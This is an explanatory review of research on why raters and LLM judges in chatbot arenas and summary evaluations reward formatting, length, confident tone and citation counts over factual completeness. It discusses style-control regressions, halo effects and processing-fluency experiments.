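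The weak correlation is also hard to interpret because the combined score mixes omissions with other defects. Notes that clinicians criticized for missing content had no higher measured omission rates than other notes. Perhaps the clinicians cared more about one important missing fact than ten minor ones, which a simple rate cannot capture. A doctor who remembers the visit may also fill a gap without noticing it. Ratings were optional, came from one site, and applied to single notes, so nobody compared two versions of a note for the same visit. Gupta and colleagues describe the correlation as evidence of direction only. The study gives good reason not to treat a high rating as proof of completeness, but it didn't test whether readable notes get higher ratings.

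### Coverage beside other features of a summary

An earlier study, *DecipherPref*, tried to rank the features that lead raters to prefer one summary over another, including coverage. Hu, Song and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one that studied length bias, used 5,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts from a dataset released by OpenAI. Raters had marked which summary was better and how sure they were. In about a quarter of the pairs, they marked the chosen summary as only "possibly" better, so many of the preferences were weak.

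The researchers labeled each summary with features such as "fluent", "high coverage of the source" or "two invented facts", using GPT-4 for many labels and simple calculations for others, such as length. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to compare features instead of systems. If raters preferred summary A to summary B, every feature of A counted as beating every feature of B, and features that both summaries shared cancelled out. The model gives each feature a strength, and the chance that one feature beats another is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths.

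| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Same purpose as the original post | 0.0742 |
| Unambiguous | 0.0591 |
| Same style as the original post | 0.0499 |
| Fluent | 0.0428 |
| High coverage of the source | 0.0395 |
| No invented facts | 0.0377 |
| Minimal coverage of the source | 0.0130 |
| Many invented facts | 0.0067 |

Purpose, clarity, style and fluency all rank above high coverage, which seems to favor writing quality over content, but the strengths suggest a more moderate preference. Fluency would beat high coverage 52% of the time (0.0428 ÷ (0.0428 + 0.0395)), which is nearly even, while high coverage would beat minimal coverage 75% of the time. Keeping the purpose of a post is also partly a matter of content, since a summary of a Reddit request for advice loses the main point if it leaves out the question.

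Hu and colleagues measured coverage by how much of the source's wording reappeared in the summary, not by counting needed facts. They note that this captures the extent of coverage rather than the importance of what the summary covers. A summary that restated the key facts in new words would therefore score worse than one that copied a long digression.

The method cannot cleanly separate the features either. Short summaries tended to have minimal coverage, and fluent ones tended to contain fewer invented facts, so a feature can seem to have a strong effect on preference because it is correlated with another feature that does. The model treats such features as independent, an assumption that Hu and colleagues call quite strong. GPT-4's labels added further error. In a manual check, 89% of its labels were correct on whether a fact was invented, and 83% on whether a fact belonged to the main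 subject.

The results also depended on the kind of text. For news articles, raters tended to favour longer summaries with fuller coverage, while for Reddit posts the advantage of length was less marked. Complex words made little difference in either direction. This finding doesn't contradict the readability explanation for the TREC votes, where the main difference was sentence length.

### Presentation as the suspected cause

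These studies show that preference and measured coverage diverge, in Search Arena in a large minority of votes. Some of the divergence must come from measurement error. A rater who cared only about facts would still disagree with a fact score when the list of facts was poor or the language model marked the text wrongly against it, and careless votes would add more mismatches. Presentation may cause the rest, but this is an inference, because the texts in every study differed in content as well as form.

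Evidence from experts who judged content separately has the same problem. *SurveyLens* (2026), a benchmark for programs that write literature surveys, had experts compare pairs of surveys on outline, content and references. Their choices on content matched their choices on outline 69.4% of the time and their choices on references 55.6% of the time. The researchers suspect that headings and section titles swayed the judgments of content. That is plausible, but programs that organize surveys better may also write better content, so the experts' choices could match even if they ignored the headings.

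Separating readability from factual coverage would require matched pairs of texts, and some experiments have partly met this requirement. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) paired human and machine articles that checked the same false claim, and kept their average lengths close, at about 351 and 334 words. Readers rated which article gave all the necessary information. But articles of similar length could still contain different facts, and the ratings measured readers' impressions of completeness rather than the number of facts in each article.

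*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) controlled content more tightly by randomly assigning people to read or hear responses. Random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference in judgments to the medium, but a comparison of text and speech is weak evidence about the effects of headings or sentence length.

*What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of votes from the French chatbot arena Compar:IA, explains why ordinary votes cannot show whether formatting itself influences users. Well-formatted answers may win more often because clear structure sways users whatever the content, or because stronger models produce clearer structure as part of a better answer. The paper concludes that separating these explanations requires an experiment that varies presentation and holds content fixed.

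## How formatting and length affect votes

Arenas don't run that experiment, but they keep the answers people voted on, so anyone with the data can count the headings, bold phrases and words in each answer and check whether the more heavily formatted one tends to win. *Style control* adds these counts to the Bradley-Terry model to estimate how each system would rank if all the systems' answers were similar in length and formatting.

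### How style control works

The method comes from *Does style matter?* (2024), an analysis by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang for LMSYS, which then ran Chatbot Arena. They wanted to explain why GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, ranked so high, and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than people's experience with them suggested.

The original analysis began by measuring each answer's length in tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and counting its headings, bold phrases and lists. The last three are written in Markdown, plain-text marks that chat programs display as formatting. A later extension, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added the number of emoji and a five-step scale of sentiment, from very negative to very positive.

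For each vote, they then calculated the difference between the two answers as a share of their total:

relative difference = (A's count − B's count) ÷ (A's count + B's count)

Dividing the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers gives −0.02 for 500 tokens against 520, but −0.33 for 20 against 40, although each gap is 20 tokens. These values are then standardized so that a difference of 1 means one standard deviation, which puts length and headings on a common scale.

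Finally, they added the standardized differences to the formula for the probability of a win:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(d + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

As before, *d* is A's rating minus B's. Each *z* is the standardized difference in one feature, and each γ is that feature's coefficient. The fitting procedure finds the ratings and coefficients that make the recorded votes most probable. If an answer exceeds its rival by one standard deviation on a feature, the model multiplies that answer's odds of winning by e^γ.

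The coefficient for length was 0.249. Since e^0.249 is 1.28, one standard deviation of extra length is associated with 28% higher odds of winning, or about a 56% chance instead of 50%. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold were much smaller, at 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. But when the researchers left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111 and the one for bold to 0.056. Longer answers tend to have more formatting, so the same votes can be attributed to either length or formatting, depending on which variables are in the model.

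The adjustment lowered Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The first-place system did not change.

In the used-car example, system A, which writes with headings, led the dense system B by 1.10, which corresponds to winning 75% of votes. If the coefficient for headings is 0.2 and A's answers have two standard deviations more headings than B's, headings account for 0.4 of that lead. The remaining 0.7 corresponds to A winning about 67% of votes if both systems used the same formatting.

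If A always uses headings and B never does, votes between these two systems alone can't determine the coefficient for headings, because A's wins could come from its rating, its headings, or any mixture of the two. The estimate has to come from answers that depart from a system's habits, such as those where a system that usually uses headings leaves them out. Style control then applies that estimate to the system's usual headings, which assumes that they win votes at the same rate as occasional ones.

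Researchers also choose how to scale these differences. With the relative difference above, one heading against none counts as much as ten against none. LMSYS adapted its approach from a 2024 correction by Dubois and colleagues, who added length to the statistical model behind the win rates of AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares answers. As LMSYS describes it, their correction divides the length difference by its standard deviation and then applies the hyperbolic tangent, which flattens out for large values. A difference of one standard deviation becomes 0.76, two become 0.96 and three become 0.995, so beyond two, extra length hardly changes the correction.

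### Style control on current leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, still uses this method. According to its *FAQ*, Arena chose the Bradley-Terry model partly because features for style control are easy to add. Arena has also released its ranking code, with a worked example of the style-controlled leaderboard.

Arena probably applies style control by default to its rankings for ordinary chat. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the Search leaderboard switched to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model by default, because response style affected search votes differently from chat votes. The switch implies that style control had been the default for Search. Raw rankings remain available, and *What Wins a Vote?* used both versions from July 2026.

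In May 2026, Arena added two more corrections of the same kind. It had begun to turn some ordinary chats into comparisons, and found that voters favored the answer on the left and systems from the company whose system wrote the earlier part of the chat. Correcting for position is easy to defend because position doesn't affect an answer's quality, but headings may well make an answer better, so correcting for them is more debatable.

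Turning style control on by default can change which model appears to lead. Compar:IA, the French arena, also does this. On July 27, 2026, GPT-5.3 was 47th in the arena's live raw ranking and first with style control, while Mistral Medium 2508 was second in the raw ranking and 28th with style control.

### The votes on Compar:IA

The French Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate run the voting site Compar:IA. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) explain in *compar:IA* that anyone can vote without an account or payment, and that many schools and universities use the site. The voters are therefore a broad but self-selected group, probably with a higher share of students than the general public.

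*What Wins a Vote?* (September 2026) examines the site's French-language votes. Its formatting analysis covers 137,113 votes on 116 models and excludes ties. About 11% of the conversations continued after the vote, so the researchers measured only the text visible when the user voted. They standardized the raw difference in each feature, whereas LMSYS standardized the relative difference, so the sizes of the two sets of coefficients aren't comparable.

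This table shows the change in the odds of winning associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature, after controlling for which models wrote the answers.

| Feature | Fitted alone | With the other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
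| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

Bold has the strongest association in every column. A 19% increase in the odds of winning turns an even contest into about 54 to 46, and an 11% increase turns it into about 53 to 47. Differences this small can still matter in a ranking, where many models are close together and some use bold far more than others.

Most of the estimates shrink from left to right because the features tend to occur together. An answer with many headings usually has bold phrases and lists too, so the estimate for a feature fitted alone also includes the effects of the others. By the last column, the estimate for lists is too small to distinguish from zero. That column uses the 127,092 votes for which every measurement was available. The estimate for bold starts at 20.4% on those votes, so its fall to 11.0% comes from the added features, not the change of sample.

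In the full model, greater length is associated with 8.3% higher odds. Varied vocabulary has the strongest positive association, with 16.8% higher odds. Vocabulary variety here is the number of different words in every 50-word stretch, divided by 50 and averaged across the answer. Unlike a simple count of different words, this measure is almost unrelated to answer length.

The number of different words in an answer may partly reflect its content. An answer that names the charging plug, the warranty period and the battery test uses more different words than one that repeats general advice. The figure fell to 11.7% when the researchers left out words such as "the" and "of", and to 13.3% when they left out capitalized words, a rough way to exclude names. They acknowledge that the measure may still reflect how specific an answer is to its topic. If so, the study's strongest result on style may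 be partly due to the facts in the answer.

Readability formulas added very little. The estimates were −0.8% for the formula designed for French, −3.7% for the Flesch-Kincaid grade, and +3.4% for a third formula; the first two were not clearly different from zero. A larger share of long sentences was associated with 3.6% lower odds, a small but statistically significant difference.

The association with bold also varied with the length of the conversation and the kind of request. In the full model, it was 15.8% when users voted after one exchange and 3.1% when they voted after several. Bold may help people judge an answer when they have little else to go on, but the difference could also arise because users who choose to continue a conversation have different questions or read more carefully. When the model included only formatting, the association was positive for every subject, from 15%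 for education to 64% for politics. For translation requests it was −12%, but this estimate was not distinguishable from zero.

The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43.

To test whether such changes bring the ranking closer to the models' abilities, the researchers compared it with seven benchmarks that don't rely on votes. The raw ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of model ability. Adjusting for formatting lowered this to 0.703, and the full adjustment lowered it to 0.635. The formatting adjustment slightly lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks, though each of these differences could be due to chance.

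There is no sign that the adjusted ranking measures ability better, but the test was not strong. Each benchmark covered only 10 to 38 of the models, and the Epoch index had no matching score for GPT-5.3. Many of the benchmarks test science, mathematics or coding, and a model can do well on those without giving complete answers to everyday questions. The researchers recommend publishing both rankings so readers can see how much a model's position depends on the adjustment.

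### Why a regression cannot show the cause

Style control makes the same correction whether headings themselves win votes or systems use more headings in better answers. In the second case, the correction removes some of the credit the better answers deserve.

Adjusting votes for length can remove credit for factual coverage. Suppose raters care only about facts. Each additional needed fact multiplies an answer's odds of winning by 1.2 and takes 30 words to state. System A always includes two more facts than system B, so its odds are 1.44 to 1 and it wins 59% of votes. An analyst who compares many systems and measures length but not facts will find that every 30 extra words multiply the odds by 1.2. If the analyst then adjusts for length, A's 60 extra words can account for its entire lead, and A and B get the same rating even though A covered more facts.

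Now suppose raters ignore facts and prefer longer answers simply because they are longer. The votes, word counts and coefficient could all be the same. The length correction would be right in this case, but the analyst couldn't tell that from the regression.

Adding a fact count to the model would solve the problem in this example. In real data, the answers would still differ in accuracy, relevance and other unmeasured ways. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better. In its work on sentiment, Arena similarly warns that positive answers may tend to be better.

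Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) includes loading time in its style control. Users of the company's chat application, who compare answers as they come in, tended to prefer the ones that loaded more slowly. Scale AI suggests that users may take a longer wait as a sign of more careful thought, but also that some unmeasured difference could explain the result.

On Compar:IA, a model's average use of formatting had a correlation of 0.60 with its raw rating. This doesn't show that voters reward formatting for its own sake, because we would also expect it if better models organized their answers more clearly.

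### Tests that change only the format

An experimenter can avoid these problems by writing the same answer in two formats. Soumik (2026) did this in *Judging the Judges* for 50 questions on mathematics, coding, creative writing, facts and following instructions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote one version of each answer in Markdown and one in plain prose. For 30 of the pairs, with the order shuffled, Soumik and a volunteer separately chose the version they would rather read and use.

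The two raters chose the Markdown version in 57% of their 60 verdicts, one in 63% and the other in 50%. They agreed on 53% of the pairs, about the rate expected by chance. Soumik excluded a second volunteer, who had picked the first answer in all 30 pairs.

Four of the five LLM judges chose Markdown far more often than humans did on the same pairs: Gemini 2.5 Pro 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83% and Llama 3.3 73%. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, close to the human figure. Soumik ran these tests in 2025, so newer judges may behave differently.

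Soumik concludes that these four judges have a bias that human readers don't share. The evidence about the judges is fairly good, since all four chose Markdown more often than even a generous estimate for the two annotators. The evidence about people is much weaker. With 60 verdicts, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so the true rate at which these annotators choose Markdown could be anywhere from 44% to 70%. One of them also knew what the test was for.

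A test this small could easily miss a real preference of the size suggested by the French votes. If Markdown won 54% of the time, an experimenter would need about a thousand independent votes to have a good chance of distinguishing this from an even split.

The two versions may also differ in content. Soumik describes their content as identical but reports no check of the facts in each. A model that turns paragraphs into bullet points can easily drop an "unless" or add a summary line, so the pairs are only approximately matched. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the pairs and was also one of the judges.

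The judges' preference also varied by subject. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Markdown version every time on factual questions but had no overall preference on creative writing. Soumik acknowledges that the judges may be responding to a real advantage of headings and lists in technical answers. If so, some of what the study calls bias would be a reasonable judgment of the format's usefulness.

Larger experiments on formatting exist in educational psychology, but they measure learning, not choices between answers. *What Wins a Vote?* cites a 2018 meta-analysis by Schneider and colleagues that combined 103 studies with 12,201 participants. On average, people remembered more and applied it better when the material had cues such as headings and emphasis. So readers may have good reason to choose a formatted answer, but these results don't show how often they would. To measure that, the French researchers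 propose that arenas randomly add or remove formatting in otherwise identical answers. In 2024, LMSYS had already announced plans for randomized trials of length and Markdown.

### Length as padding and as content

Length is harder to interpret than headings, because a preference for longer answers may be a preference for more content.

Scale AI's users strongly favored longer answers when the difference in length was large. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Most of the remaining votes were presumably ties, so the longer answer won roughly three quarters of the votes that picked a winner. But 2,000 tokens is about 1,500 English words, so the shorter answer may well have left out things the user wanted.

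On Compar:IA, extra length mattered most when the answers were short. Among answers below the median length, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer answers. The first few hundred words may contain most of what people need, or voters may stop reading partway through. The data can't separate these explanations, but they suggest that a single correction for length doesn't suit both short and long answers.

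Soumik tried to separate padding from content by giving LLM judges two kinds of answer pairs. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded short answers from an average of 64 words to 178, adding elaboration but no new facts. In the second, Soumik cut complete answers from about 485 words to about 182, so the longer version contained more information.

All five judges correctly chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of the second kind of pair. They differed on the padded answers. Soumik scored each judge as the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. Llama scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored the shorter answers at −0.12.

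More elaborate instructions did not remove the preference for padding. When Soumik told the judges to reason step by step before deciding, GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. In 16 of the 50 padded pairs, the version meant to be longer was actually shorter than the original, and Soumik does not report checking whether the others added facts. A buyer might also find useful content in what the person building the test considers elaboration, such as an explanation of how to read a battery report.

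The same question arises with summaries, where a few more words may be enough to add another fact. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four language models summarize 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and asked four LLM judges to compare the results. In the first drafts, the longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer than losers on average. The correlation between the length gap and the verdict was only about 0.25 even though the longer summary usually won, so a low correlation with length is poor evidence that length hardly matters.

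The researchers then had every model revise its summary to about a tenth of the article's length. After this change, judges preferred the longer summary in about 57% of decided pairs. The researchers take this lower rate as a sign that the judges had favored wordiness, and that the remaining preferences depend more on content.

That may be right, but differences between the models could also explain the fall. The models varied greatly in how often their first drafts met the length target, with gpt-oss-120b meeting it 60% of the time and GLM-4.5-Air only 7%. If one model usually wrote longer summaries and the judges liked them for other reasons, the longer summary would often win. Once all the summaries were about equally long, that model's summary would less often be the longer one, so the longer summary's win rate would fall toward 50% even if the model kept winning. Checking whether the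 same models won before and after the revision would help separate the two explanations.

When the two summaries were the same length and the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the summaries reversed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they find little difference in quality. Their study measures only the judges' consistency, so it doesn't show whether human readers would also have preferred the longer drafts.

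People don't always favor the longer text. In the first batch at TREC 2026, NIST's raters preferred the system with the shorter reports, although brevity may not have been the reason. The raters in *DecipherPref* favored longer summaries more clearly for summaries of news articles than for those of Reddit posts.

The clearest preferences for longer text thus come from chatbot users comparing answers of very different lengths, and from raters and LLM judges comparing short news summaries. In both settings, the shorter text may omit something important. The main human evidence against a preference for length comes from assessors reading reports of 800 words or more, where another 150 words may add too little to justify the effort of reading them. That explanation would fit the weaker association among long answers on Compar:IA, but these studies also differ in their readers, tasks and systems,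 so text length may not explain the contrast.

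## Ease of reading, confident tone and the effort of checking facts

Style control shows which features tend to go with a win, but not how a rater chooses between two answers. A rater comparing the two used-car answers can see the headings, bold phrases and length before reading a word, and can tell within a few sentences whether the writing is clear and sounds confident. But to check whether a battery warranty lasts eight years, the rater has to leave the page, find the manufacturer's terms and read them, then do the same for every other claim that matters.

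Raters seldom have time to check facts. Two 300-word answers take about two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute, and if each fact takes a minute to look up, checking ten facts adds ten minutes. Hosking and colleagues paid crowdworkers £0.30 to give overall scores to a pair of texts, and the median pay came to more than £13 an hour, which works out at less than a minute and a half per pair.

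Missing facts should be even harder to catch than false ones. A rater can check for false statements by looking up each claim in the text, but to find an omission, they need to know what else should be there. A car buyer who doesn't know that a garage can measure a battery's remaining capacity won't notice that an answer fails to mention it, and people often ask a question because they don't know what the answer should contain. Bad formatting is much easier to spot, since anyone can see a long, unbroken block of text, even if they know nothing about cars.

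Comparing two answers helps a little in noticing omissions. If one answer mentions that the warranty passes to a new owner, the rater can look for that fact in the other. But they have to remember it and recognize it in different words, and the comparison won't reveal a fact that both answers leave out. This reasoning is plausible, but the experiments below don't test it directly. They deal with false or doubtful statements, which should be easier to notice than missing facts.

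### Which errors lower a score

In their 2023 study, Hosking and colleagues tested how much different errors lower a text's overall score. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were existing human-written versions. One group of crowdworkers scored the texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group checked each text for ten kinds of error, including repetition, irrelevant content, false statements and refusal of a reasonable request.

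The researchers then fitted a regression that predicts the overall score from the errors. Each error's weight is the expected drop in score when that error is present. Refusals had the largest weight. The weights were much smaller for false statements and for misstatements of material in the request, such as a summary that changes what the article reported. Four kinds of error had zero weight, but they were too rare for this to mean much.

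The small weight for false statements may mean that raters didn't care much about them or didn't notice them. It may also mean that the error marks were unreliable, since a regression tends to underestimate the effect of anything that researchers measure badly. The crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so some of the difference in weight may come from the marking rather than from what raters valued.

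None of the ten errors was a missing fact. Hosking and colleagues drew partly on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, one of which is to be as informative as the situation requires, but not more so. They used this maxim to justify counting repetition as an error, though it would also have justified counting omissions. The experiment shows that overall scores can hide factual errors, but it doesn't estimate how much an omission lowers a score.

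### First impressions and the halo effect

As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues replaced one text in some pairs with the same model's answer to a different request. Raters ranked the mismatched text below its partner more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were reading with some care.

A text that answers the wrong question deserves a low mark for relevance, but its statements can still be true. The raters who checked for errors nevertheless marked these mismatched texts as less factual and more self-contradictory, though they didn't mark them down for repetition or formatting. The researchers suspect that raters formed a bad first impression and then expected to find other faults. Some raters may instead have read "factually incorrect" as "wrong answer to this question", although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request.

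The halo effect is the influence of a general impression on judgments of particular qualities. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, demonstrated it with two seven-minute interviews of the same college instructor, a Belgian with a noticeable accent. The instructor answered the same questions warmly in one interview and coldly in the other, and each of 118 students saw one version. Most students who saw the warm version found the instructor's physical appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold version found it irritating. Students who saw the cold version also gave lower ratings to the instructor's mannerisms and accent.

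To check whether the instructor had just smiled more in the warm interview, the researchers showed both versions without sound to 34 other students, whose ratings of appearance and mannerisms hardly differed between the two. What the instructor said must therefore have changed how the first group judged the instructor's looks. Most students denied this when asked. Those who saw the cold version tended to report the opposite, that the instructor's appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like the instructor less. Raters' explanations of their own votes should therefore be treated with caution, because someone who prefers an answer for its layout may sincerely say that it was more complete.

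*When You're Hot, You're Hot!* reports a later experiment with a similar result. Students who believed a lecturer was warm rated the lecturer as a more effective teacher than students who believed the same lecturer was cold did. But looks and teaching style are partly matters of taste, while a statement about a warranty is true or false. Nisbett and Wilson describe an earlier experiment that is closer to rating texts. Male students gave an essay a higher mark when they thought an attractive woman had written it, especially when the essay was poor. They had the whole essay in front of them, so they could have judged it on its merits.

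### Confident tone

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave five models hidden instructions to write cautiously, assertively, in simple language or in complex language, and also collected answers without them. As before, one group of crowdworkers scored quality and another marked errors. A third group rated how assertive and how complex each text was. The researchers checked 300 of the 1,500 texts for errors themselves to estimate the true error rates.

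The table shows the percentage of texts in which each group found a factual error, leaving out texts that refused the request.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers found too few errors in every style, but tone made a large difference. They reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in the cautious texts, but less than a tenth as many in the assertive texts. They thought the assertive texts were the most accurate, although the researchers found about twice as many errors in them as in the cautious ones.

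These comparisons rest on few texts. Judging from the percentages, the researchers found factual errors in 14 of the 57 assertive texts they checked and 6 of the 48 cautious ones, a difference that may be due to chance. There is better evidence that the crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive texts. Their shortfall was about 17 percentage points larger for those texts, with a margin of error of roughly 15 points. The researchers' expectations may also have affected how closely they read each style.

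Raters trusted confident texts and also liked them. The correlation between assertiveness and overall quality was 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that a confident tone may make a text seem better, or a good text may seem more confident.

The instructions also changed the content of the answers, as well as their tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model with the cautious instruction wrote that it knew little about it and described how to make ordinary gin. With the assertive instruction, it gave a recipe for sloe gin. A rater who preferred the second answer may have done so for the recipe rather than the tone. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. The texts are therefore not matched pairs, and the correlation of 0.68 probably overstates how much raters care about tone alone.

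The same problem affects a finding about training. Llama 2, the only model in the experiment trained by reinforcement learning from human preferences, sounded more assertive than the others at the same level of quality. If raters reward confidence, training on their choices could well produce this result. But the models differed in other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. All the models date from 2023, and newer ones make fewer elementary mistakes, so the error rates in the table are out of date, though people may still trust confident text for the same reasons.

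### Do people prefer text that is easier to read?

In this experiment, language complexity and quality scores had a positive correlation of 0.53. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest account of readability, in which raters prefer shorter words and sentences.

Part of the correlation probably comes from tone, because raters also found simple texts less assertive. The simple texts may also have been unusually unappealing, because the models were told to write as if talking to a child and the raters were adults. The researchers also counted somewhat fewer factual errors in the complex texts. The complexity in this experiment came mainly from expert vocabulary, whereas the less-preferred system in the first batch at TREC 2026 used 35-word sentences. Raters could reasonably welcome technical terms and still dislike very long sentences.

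Other evidence suggests that needless complexity makes a bad impression. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, varied the complexity of texts in three experiments, and readers judged the writers of the more complex versions to be less intelligent. The difference may lie in whether the long words add information. "State of health" is a technical term that a car buyer can use at a garage, while "utilize" means no more to the buyer than "use".

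Psychologists usually explain a preference for easy text by processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in information. According to this theory, people can mistake this feeling of ease for a sign that a statement is true. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested this by showing 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, in colors that were either easy or harder to read. The students judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than the harder-to-read ones, which they judged true at about the rate expected by chance.

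Changing only the color of a statement tests the effect of reading ease much more cleanly than comparing two chatbot answers, because the words stay the same. But the effect found this way was small, and a recent attempt to reproduce a similar finding failed. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies that varied the color contrast of statements. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the change did make reading easier, but they didn't judge them true more often. After combining their results with earlier studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

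Other findings about fluency have also been hard to replicate. FORRT's *Effects of Fluency on Psychological Distance and Mental Construal*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat a 2008 experiment by Alter and Oppenheimer, and it failed. Fluency may still be one reason people trust clear text, but experiments on color contrast only weakly support this.

Experiments with hard-to-read fonts give no reason to expect raters to check dense answers more carefully than clear ones, though long sentences may work differently from fonts. If raters did check dense answers more carefully, they might catch more mistakes in them, which would make the clear versions look more accurate than they are. The best-known support for the idea that difficult text makes people think harder came from an experiment in which 40 people solved trick mathematics problems, and those who saw the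 problems in a hard-to-read font did better. *Disfluent fonts don't help people solve math problems* (Meyer, Frederick and co-authors, 2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, and the advantage disappeared. Across more than 7,000 people, the average score was 1.43 out of 3 with an easy font and 1.42 with a hard one, according to The Learning Scientists' *The Elusive Effect of Font Disfluency on Problem Solving* (2016). The hard fonts slowed people slightly without making them more analytical.

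Readability is also difficult to measure. In *Readability Reconsidered*, Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025) compared 15 common measures with readability labels in five collections of English text. The Flesch-Kincaid reading-ease score's rank correlations with the labels ranged in strength from 0.32 to 0.58. An LLM judge given no examples did better, at 0.49 to 0.73. Readability formulas had little association with votes on Compar:IA and no clear one at TREC 2026, perhaps partly because the formulas miss much of what makes a text easy to read.

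Belem and colleagues also analyzed people's reasons for 90 readability judgments. Wording was the most common reason, but people also mentioned examples, the amount of detail and how advanced the topic was. Perceived readability therefore depends partly on content. If a writer removes a paragraph on battery chemistry from an answer about used cars, readers may well find the answer easier to read, but it will also contain fewer facts. Researchers could then mistake a vote for the shorter version for a preference for clear style, when the important change was the omission.

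### Longer explanations and extra citations

Experiments on explanations separate confidence from accuracy more clearly because they keep the answer the same. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants saw a question and a language model's answer, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025 (UC Irvine, 2025).

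In the main experiment on length, 179 people each judged 40 answers to trivia or multiple-choice questions. Some answers came with a long explanation, typically 64 to 115 words depending on the model, and others with a short one of 24 to 34 words. The rest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People were more confident in answers with a short explanation than in those with none, and most confident in those with a long one. There was strong evidence that long and short explanations affected confidence differently, as the data were 25 times as probable if there was a difference as if there was none.

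Long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this as the chance that a participant would give a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, where guessing gives 0.50, and the difference between the two scores is small enough to be noise. So the long explanations made people more willing to believe the answers, including the wrong ones.

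The participants had little chance to check the answers. Most lacked specialist knowledge of the subjects, and the researchers told those with trivia questions not to look up the answers. When participants overruled the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's original answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. The experiment shows how length affects belief when readers have only the text, so it doesn't show that readers who could check would choose not to. Participants also rated confidence rather than choosing between answers, though people will presumably often prefer an answer they find more believable.

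Citations are meant to solve this problem by telling readers where to check. A reader can see nine citations at a glance but has to open nine pages to learn whether they support the answer. *Search Arena* tested whether voters reward citations that don't support the answer. The researchers added citation counts to a Bradley-Terry model, as in style control. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, so each standard deviation of extra citations corresponded to about 23% higher odds of winning.

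For about 780 conversations, a language model compared each cited claim with the web page behind it and labeled the page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so voters favored answers with more irrelevant citations almost as strongly as those with more supporting ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear association with votes.

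The near equality suggests that most voters didn't open the links, but the result is only a correlation. An answer with more cited claims usually makes more claims, and a claim can be true and useful even when its citation links to the wrong page. The researchers acknowledge that the number of citations may correlate with coverage and factual accuracy, but they did not test this. So voters might have rewarded the additional content, whether or not the citations supported it.

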